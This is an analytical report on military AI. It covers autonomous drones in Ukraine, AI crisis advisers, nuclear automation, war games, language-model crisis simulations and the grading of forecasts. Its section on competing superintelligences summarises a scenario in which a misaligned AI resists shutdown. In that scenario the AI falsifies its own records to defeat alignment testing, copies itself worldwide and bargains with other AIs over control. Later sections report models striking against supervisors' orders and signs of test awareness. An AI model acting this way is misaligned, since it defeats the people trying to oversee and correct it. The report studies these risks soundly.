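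Militaries have reasons besides speed to let drones finish attacks without an operator. A radio link lets an operator approve each attack, but the enemy can jam it. According to the website Trench Art, Ukrainian units responded by letting AI steer drones through the last part of their flight, first with small short-range drones in 2025 and then with longer-range ones in 2026. A force that launches 1,000 drones also needs far fewer people if each drone can finish its attack without a pilot.

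Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than its enemy and that AI was a matter of survival, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. But speed helps only if the decisions are good enough. An army gains nothing from speed if its drones hit its own soldiers or are wasted on decoys. Competition therefore gives armies a reason to remove human approval only where machines are already fairly reliable, or where they could not otherwise attack, such as under heavy jamming.

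#### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Ukraine and Russia have automated most of the steps in an attack, but people still mostly decide whether to make it. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Russian Shahed drone with 95 per cent of the process automated, though a person still had to click once. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones against targets inside Russia in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet can detect, track and attack a target autonomously, but this doesn't show how often its operators let it choose.

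Russian drones have similar abilities. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that picks its own targets. In 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, which can also find and strike targets on its own.

Drones may already have attacked people without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. In November 2025, Ukrainian developers were still wary of relying entirely on AI, according to BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that human oversight remained critical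 in decisions to attack.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, concludes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be fighting within a few years. Most drones in Ukraine attack people, vehicles and buildings rather than other drones. Interceptor drones come closest to machines fighting machines, and they are fairly safe to automate because the Shahed drones they target carry no crew. The main danger is that an interceptor mistakes a passenger plane for a drone.

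#### The American command

The United States is preparing to use drones on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would unite scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer.

A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass it.

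The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones do. The mission does not settle whether a person must approve each strike. But if the command succeeds, American forces will have more drones than they can easily find operators for, and the pressure to let the drones act alone will grow.

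### When both governments ask an AI

An AI adviser might estimate the chance that an enemy is about to attack, suggest a response or predict how the enemy would react, but it doesn't fire weapons itself. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, says such systems can give commanders a quicker and more accurate picture of the battlefield, but warns that relying on them too much could cause unintended clashes and leave less time for diplomacy.

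Overreliance can make human approval meaningless. An officer who has to judge 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. If most of them are right, the officer will probably stop checking. Scharre compares this to drivers who trusted Tesla's Autopilot too much, some of whom died. An AI system that gives advice in a crisis is harder to check than a driving program, because engineers can test a car on real roads but have no surprise nuclear attacks to test a warning system on. If the system estimates a 70 per cent chance of an attack, nobody can tell whether the estimate is right, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones it used.

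Bad data can mislead an AI adviser even if nobody is trying to deceive it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer system called VRYAN to look for signs of a coming American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB officers got credit for sending reports, so they sent many, and much of the information was worthless.

An enemy can deliberately mislead an AI adviser. Rendall and colleagues note that even the best AI systems are vulnerable to clever manipulation. This has a precedent in financial markets, where the London trader Navinder Sarao placed large fake orders, including on the day of the 2010 crash, to mislead other traders and their programs. He later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. An enemy might similarly use decoys or faked radio traffic to make an adviser report a false attack or miss a real one. A third country or an armed group could do the same to try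 to start a war between others.

#### Shared errors

Governments can guard against a faulty warning system by checking its alarms with a second system, but this helps much less if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. An alarm then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a second system of the same quality confirms the alarm, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. But if they learned from the same data and the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance is only about 2 per cent. This is why Scharre wants important warnings confirmed by systems with completely separate algorithms and data.

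Rival governments' AI advisers might share errors too, especially if one country's developers trained their model on the answers of the other country's model. If both advisers overrated the benefit of striking first, both would tell their governments to hurry, and each government would rightly fear that the other was getting the same advice. But if the advisers were right, their similarity could help, because they might agree about who would win a war, which would remove one of the main reasons for fighting it.

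Simulated crises give some evidence of how language models behave as advisers, but the evidence is indirect because no real leaders or lives are involved.

#### Automation around nuclear weapons

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass on the warning. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and correctly reported a false alarm. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place. It might have reasoned just as well, but Petrov relied on his understanding of the purpose of a nuclear attack, and there have been no real nuclear exchanges from which an AI could learn this.

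The political scientist Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, similarly argues that during the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed both sides would act with perfect rationality might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

The closest precedent for automated launch is the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to retaliate. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version but left the launch decision to the officers.

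The dead hand also shows why automation can look attractive. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is false instead of launching as soon as it arrives. But this advantage depends on the system never mistaking something else for a nuclear attack. Nuclear weapons must always work when a leader orders their use and never work otherwise, which nuclear planners call the always/never dilemma. Automation makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

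In 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep people in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but the promise still allows AI to warn of an attack and recommend a response. Scharre would like it to include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and to define human control.

### Superintelligences that compete for control

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a fictional American company called OpenBrain dominates AI development. Its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, and in one of the two endings OpenBrain shuts it down without a fight. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions: two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists.

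The new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is somewhat more competent and that AI is better at manipulating people. It keeps the original dates to make comparison easier, although 2027 is not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI. The plot depends more on how fast AI improves once it starts doing AI research than on the exact dates.

Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading AI is also misaligned. The two secretly cooperate, and the Chinese system, now called Deep-2, becomes far more capable. In the United States, officials have Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, test each other for hidden goals. Elara-3 is well aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the results are unclear. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

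China also decides to shut down its copy, but Agent-4 first sends itself to computers around the world. It then publishes its own parameters and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and many countries let it choose targets for drones and cruise missiles. In December 2027, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but, on Elara-3's advice, goes no further.

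Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a wider war. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and much of that depended on turning people against each other. When the Americans hold back, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 and the White House agree. A public arms control treaty, which doesn't mention the bargain, shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing. Over the following year, factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI the three systems design to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. The deal holds, and Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes. Humanity settles its quarter of space.

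The scenario's author chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out, and thinks it also plausible that the deal collapses and a world war follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped select the events, finds them a little too fast and too optimistic. The story is less useful as a forecast than as an example of how a misaligned AI could gain military power without building any weapons. Frightened governments put Agent-4 in charge of their weapons, and it hacks into the weapons they don't hand over.

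### Would they fight or bargain?

War wastes things that both sides want, whether they are states or AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly equal power. If one side were vastly stronger, it would have little reason to bargain. He finds three reasons why bargaining could fail.

- **Disagreement about strength.** People and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.
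- **Shifts in power.** An AI that is improving quickly can't credibly promise to accept today's terms next year.
- **No obvious limits.** Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a border, because each has cities and borders of its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare in return.

The same reasons apply to conflict between AI systems, though not equally. Two AIs might find it easier to agree on limits, since both need data centres and electricity. They might also be better at estimating each other's strength. But in the AI Futures Project's scenario, even a week of mutual testing fails to produce a clear result, because one of the AIs cheats.

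Power shifts are the hardest problem, for the same reason they can lead states to preventive war. In the scenario, Elara-3 will soon be strong enough to defeat the other two AIs, so it has an incentive to promise them three-quarters of the universe and take it back later. The three AIs solve this by building an enforcer, Consensus-1, that none of them can overrule. This takes nearly a year, during which inspectors have to find almost all the world's hidden AI chips. The AIs also have to be sure that Consensus-1 will want what they designed it to want, and even they are not entirely confident of that. This kind of bargain therefore depends on solving the alignment problem, which caused the conflict in the first place.

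The terms of the deal also need explaining, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75 per cent of the universe with only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. In Fearon's model, a side with those odds can expect about 10 per cent of the stake, plus at most whatever its opponent would give up to avoid the costs of war. If the Americans cared equally about every part of the universe, they would accept this deal only if a war would cost them at least 65 per cent of its value. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid deaths and would rather have a small share for certain than risk everything. Its opponents don't care about human deaths and are willing to gamble, so they can demand a larger share.

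Rendall and colleagues describe a danger that could arise before any bargaining. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

### How AI could make war less likely

AI could help leaders understand what an enemy is doing. In early 2022 American intelligence saw Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine and shared what it knew with sceptical European allies. Sharing it didn't prevent the invasion, but Russia lost much of the advantage of surprise. If AI made such preparations even harder to hide, surprise attacks would be less tempting. Scharre sees the same effect on the front line in Ukraine, where drones spot troops gathering for an assault, so the defenders have time to prepare. This seems to be one reason the front has moved so little.

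Machines also don't panic. A frightened soldier may fire too soon, but a drone has no life to protect and can wait until the target is identified with more confidence. Governments may also be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for a death. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute because, he said, killing 150 people would not be a proportionate response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But cheap drones could also make governments more willing to provoke each other, because they have less to lose, so the overall effect is unclear.

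The Harvard study group adds that some military AI systems can pause an attack when they detect civilians. This is a small version of the circuit breaker that Scharre says war lacks, but it works only if the system's owner wants to protect civilians.

These benefits come mostly from AI that informs people or helps defenders, while the worst dangers come from AI that acts on information before anyone has checked it. A state could in principle get the benefits without the dangers, but the same software that spots an attack early can also find targets for a surprise attack, as Fearon's example of the western Pacific shows.

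### Brakes on escalation

A state can do some things by itself to limit escalation. It could program its systems to reply to any attack with less force than they think the enemy used. In the earlier example, suppose one side still replies with 1.1 times the force of the last strike, but the other replies with only 0.8 times. Every pair of moves then multiplies the violence by 0.88, and after a minute it has fallen to about 15 per cent of its original level. One side can therefore stop a flash war as long as its reductions more than offset the other side's increases. However, the restrained side takes more damage than it inflicts, and an enemy who learned of the setting could exploit it.

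A government can forbid its autonomous weapons to operate outside a set zone, or near a border or another nuclear power's forces. The enemy can see roughly where drones fly, so it can tell whether they are staying within these limits. To stay within them, the drones have to know where they are, and jamming or false satellite signals can confuse them. Such limits are much harder to apply to malware. Stuxnet, for example, was meant for Iran's centrifuges but spread to computers in many other countries.

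A recall order lets a commander call off an attack after launch. Autonomy is useful when an enemy jams communications, but that jamming also blocks the recall order, and an enemy who could fake the order could send a whole swarm home. A safer design is a drone that disarms itself after a fixed time unless it gets permission to continue. Commanders may dislike this because an enemy could then defeat the drone just by jamming it.

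**Human approval for major strikes.** Countries could require a person to approve attacks on large or sensitive targets, while letting machines respond to incoming missiles and drones automatically. This would give leaders time for the most important decisions, and it resembles the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. It would not cover a battle made up of hundreds of strikes that are each too small to need approval. Limiting the total number of automatic strikes per hour would help.

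Scharre thinks that a ban on all autonomous weapons is unrealistic, but that states might accept a ban on those that target people rather than tanks or ships. Armies would lose less by giving up these weapons, and many people find them especially repugnant. Such a ban would do little to prevent a flash war, however, because the weapons most likely to start one are those that target missiles, aircraft and other machines.

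## What war games, simulated crises and past forecasts show

No two great powers have gone through a serious crisis with advanced AI on both sides, so researchers test their ideas about such a crisis indirectly. Some ask people to play the governments and companies involved, and others have language models play national leaders. Researchers can also check old forecasts against what happened.

### Games with human players

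*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes an early war game with many autonomous systems on both sides. Players acted for countries in an imagined East Asian conflict and showed resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines. The machines' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended. This fits the warnings about flash wars, but a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen.

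Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, between September 2020 and July 2024, and drew on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the United States government, the Chinese government and two technology companies.

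In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep any of these choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

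Across the games, companies repeatedly raced each other and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it in their own research. They usually sided with their home country. Players stole models or research secrets in nearly every game. The bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Earlier uses of force were mostly over Taiwan, and cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it.

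Agreements were possible but hard to keep. Players usually reached them only after governments had taken control of their companies or partnered with them. Talks that began near the end, under time pressure, mostly failed, and hasty deals often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting in the last few minutes. The best results came when players saw the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

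Some of these results follow from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments fall behind. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, but this is weak evidence that leads are short, because the facilitator could announce a scientific breakthrough to everyone, which makes ties more likely. Ties also make a bad ending more likely, because each team rolls separately for safety and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would fall from 80 per cent with one system to 51 per cent with three.

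War games also have to end, so a player who breaks a treaty in the last five minutes never faces the consequences. A real government has to live with them unless its betrayal wins a decisive advantage.

The findings come from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had shared notes over the years, so their impressions were not independent, and they had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most games took place in Britain, the United States or online. In at least 25 of them, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their background makes their moves better informed, but it also means that many arrived with similar ideas about how an AI race would go, and the games are a poor guide to what officials in Beijing would do.

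#### What the players believed about being first

In RAND's more recent exercise, Two Moonshots, players advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. First, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

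The players all had the same reports, but their advice depended on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. How much they feared a Chinese lead also affected whether they would consider measures that helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about the threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

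Two officials could agree on everything in the intelligence report and still give the president opposite advice because they disagreed about how long a lead lasts. The players recognised this, and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They also had to decide whether to believe a 12-month deadline and a company's announcement that it had built AGI. Both could be wrong, and the company had an obvious interest in being believed.

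The exercise can't show whether China would start such a programme, because the scenario begins with one. That opening probably pushes the discussion towards competition. If the first message had been a Chinese offer to slow down, the same players might have spent their time working out how to verify it.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can simulate hundreds of crises with language models in the time it takes to gather a dozen experts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put models in charge of invented countries, where they could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but every model escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, and most had rare outbursts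 of violence or nuclear use. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both AI models and national security experts. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and hardly adjusted to different kinds of opponent. How the researchers described the scenario also had a large effect.

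#### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne wanted longer crises in which a player could build a reputation and exploit it. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 329 turns in all. In each turn, both models announced an intended action and then privately chose their actual one. Their options ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

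At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Models' actions reached that level three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games and could only escalate the conflict.

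GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. It used them in every game with a deadline, and won 75 per cent of those games. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as one about a regime's survival, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. Payne thinks the models behaved too consistently across scenarios for that to explain all of it.

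The briefing also told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted this line as a reason to threaten a full-scale nuclear strike. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it kept citing its own unpredictability as an asset, but in some of these games Gemini was playing the one leader the briefing described as unpredictable.

#### A much lower rate

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and eight models were asked to recommend a course of action from a short list. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent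 of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Some of the gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 20 games out of 21 arises because the first figure is per move and the second is per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models or the set-up, such as an opponent who hits back.

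The benchmark's most useful finding for anyone considering using such a model is that it can give very different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42 per cent.

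The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, but 10 per cent for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the rate by up to 8 percentage points, and the increase was clear in only three of the eight models.

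#### One model in three tests

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made nuclear use as tempting as possible. Nine models advised a country about to play the last round of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Each model played three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each.

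GPT-5.2 took part in Touchent's test as well as in the other two, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five options | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis against an armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis that it might lose when time runs out | 100% of games |
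| Touchent | The last move against a rival that can't retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs |

A headline figure for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons is therefore almost meaningless without a description of the game.

Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. In the version where its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. In the Japanese runs, Claude often brought up the moral cost of a strike, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may be the reason, though the models never mentioned either city. Five of the nine models launched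 in most runs in either language.

#### Tests of cooperation

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would show restraint when restraint was better for everyone. It used 1,535 short stories, each built around a simple two-player game. In one story, a defence minister has to choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

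Fifteen models, each playing against a copy of itself, missed the best joint outcome in 39 per cent of the stories on average. They reached it in 47 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas, 57 per cent of trust dilemmas and 77 per cent of games of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. The models differed greatly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. Results were about 6 points worse when different models played each other.

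The way the games were presented also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When they presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as numbers alone, without a story, the models nearly always made the selfish choice. A defence ministry that gave its AI adviser a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described the situation in words.

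Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the results by adding text about messages, contracts, payments or a mediator. A trusted mediator who privately told each side what to do worked best, raising the share of good outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. This is encouraging, but the prompt supplied a mediator both sides could trust, and finding one is most of the difficulty in real diplomacy. Contracts backfired in Chicken, where a rival's promise to back down can be a reason to press harder. When models read that the other driver would swerve, they often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent.

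### What this says about systems in use

These tests are good at finding weaknesses without a real crisis. For example, they can show that a model's advice changes with the language of the prompt or from one run to the next, which makes it unsafe to rely on a single answer. They can also compare models under identical conditions. They are much worse at predicting how often a system in a real command centre would recommend an attack.

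A military system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and people read its output before they act. Jensen and colleagues expect such a system to behave differently from the bare models they tested, and want each one tested separately. Touchent used a board game partly because several models have safeguards that make them refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. In real use, a refusal might be safer than the launches in the game, or it might leave an officer without advice when they need it.

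Limiting models to fixed answers can also distort the results. In the arms control scenarios, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of them refused about 70 per cent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases and proposed conditional cooperation each time. So at least some of the apparent hostility to arms control came from the lack of a middle option.

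A model might also behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in about 0.3 per cent of samples. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can react to a clue without writing about it, and most of the stories involve extreme choices that few users would describe to a chatbot.

Of these researchers, only Lamparth and colleagues gave human experts the same task as the models. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether a model that threatens nuclear war in 15 per cent of crises is more aggressive than the people it would advise.

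### How dated forecasts turned out

Of these tests, only forecasts can be checked against real events, although forecasters often help with the checking. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, the month-by-month story of OpenBrain, Agent-4 and their Chinese rivals that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Their stated aim was predictive accuracy, and they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI.

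Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. His 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted how AI would develop over the following years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That assessment is not independent, because Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors.

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the speed they had predicted. For example, they had expected the best score on a software repair test to be 85 per cent in mid-2025, and it was 74.5 per cent. But OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

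The overall figure depends a good deal on the method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. The median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75 per cent, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the same group gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent. The group had dropped some old predictions by then, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. At 75 per cent of the predicted speed, a company would have an AI by mid-2027 that it valued more than all its human programmers.

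#### The race and military AI

Fewer of the predictions concern states and armies, but these are more relevant to an arms race. Two come from outside the scenario. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which said that autonomous weapons were feasible within years rather than decades. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme.

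| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons feasible within years (2015 letter) | Russia and Ukraine have drones that can pick their own targets, but people still approve most attacks |
| Thousands of Replicator systems by August 2025 | Hundreds by that date, according to press reports |
| Leading American AI company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025 (*AI 2027*) | A lead of 0 to 2 months |
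| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | About four months on one broad measure, perhaps more in practice |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | No public sign of it |
| Pentagon starts to contract directly with the leading company in late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 |

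The biggest miss in *AI 2027* is about China. In its scenario, "China Wakes Up" in mid-2026, and the Communist Party brings the country's separate AI companies together in one national effort. The authors' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says this seems not to have happened, but notes that they are not experts on China. Moonshot and Z.ai were still separate companies that autumn. The scenario for 2026 also includes nothing like the dialogue and the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached that September and November.

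This kind of scoring would not detect a secret Chinese programme. It is also too early to judge the scenario's most dramatic military events, including China's theft of a leading American model, because they are set in 2027. The scenario correctly predicted that the Chinese companies would stay close behind, though its authors suspect that the four-month estimate slightly understates the gap.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay that argued for an American race to superintelligence, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its major predictions. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and the prediction that open-source models would fade was clearly wrong. The best open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders, so a government that raced ahead would find it harder to keep its lead than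 the essay assumed.

In both works, the predictions that failed most clearly were about the race itself, while those about AI's abilities have held up fairly well. Two failures are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because forecasters can extrapolate from past trends in computing power or test scores, and they have no comparable trend for what a party leadership will decide.

#### Who has been too optimistic

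Other reviews of past forecasts suggest that a cautious forecaster should not simply expect everything to take longer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

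Forecasters can also overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the software repair test by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81 per cent. Respondents also predicted that AI companies would earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

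None of this directly tests forecasts about war. Superforecasters would be the obvious people to ask about the chance of a conflict over AI progress if they had not predicted that progress poorly. They may still be good judges of how governments behave, but they would need a better understanding of the technology those governments are reacting to.

### Assumptions that come back as results

The results of all three tests partly reflect their designers' assumptions. The rules of Intelligence Rising make companies race, players in Two Moonshots are told that China is racing, and accidents in Payne's tournament can only escalate the conflict. In a written scenario, the writer chooses when Beijing starts to take AI seriously. A result is more informative when it goes against the design. For example, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without using a nuclear weapon, even though the game offered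 many reasons to escalate.

The tests also draw on one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that war games helped shape *AI 2027*, so the scenario and the games unsurprisingly contain similar thefts and races. Payne based his ladder of options on the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, and found that the models reasoned much as Kahn did. The models had probably learned from Kahn and his many readers, as Payne recognises, so their agreement with him does little to confirm his theory.

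War games and simulated crises lack the fear present in a real crisis. Payne suggests that dread of nuclear war restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that language models may not share it. Human players don't feel much of it either, because the game doesn't put them in danger. Real crises are hard to use as a check on simulations, because there have been few between nuclear powers and none has ended in nuclear use. Nobody knows how close those crises came to nuclear war, so there is no known rate of nuclear use to compare with a simulation's results.

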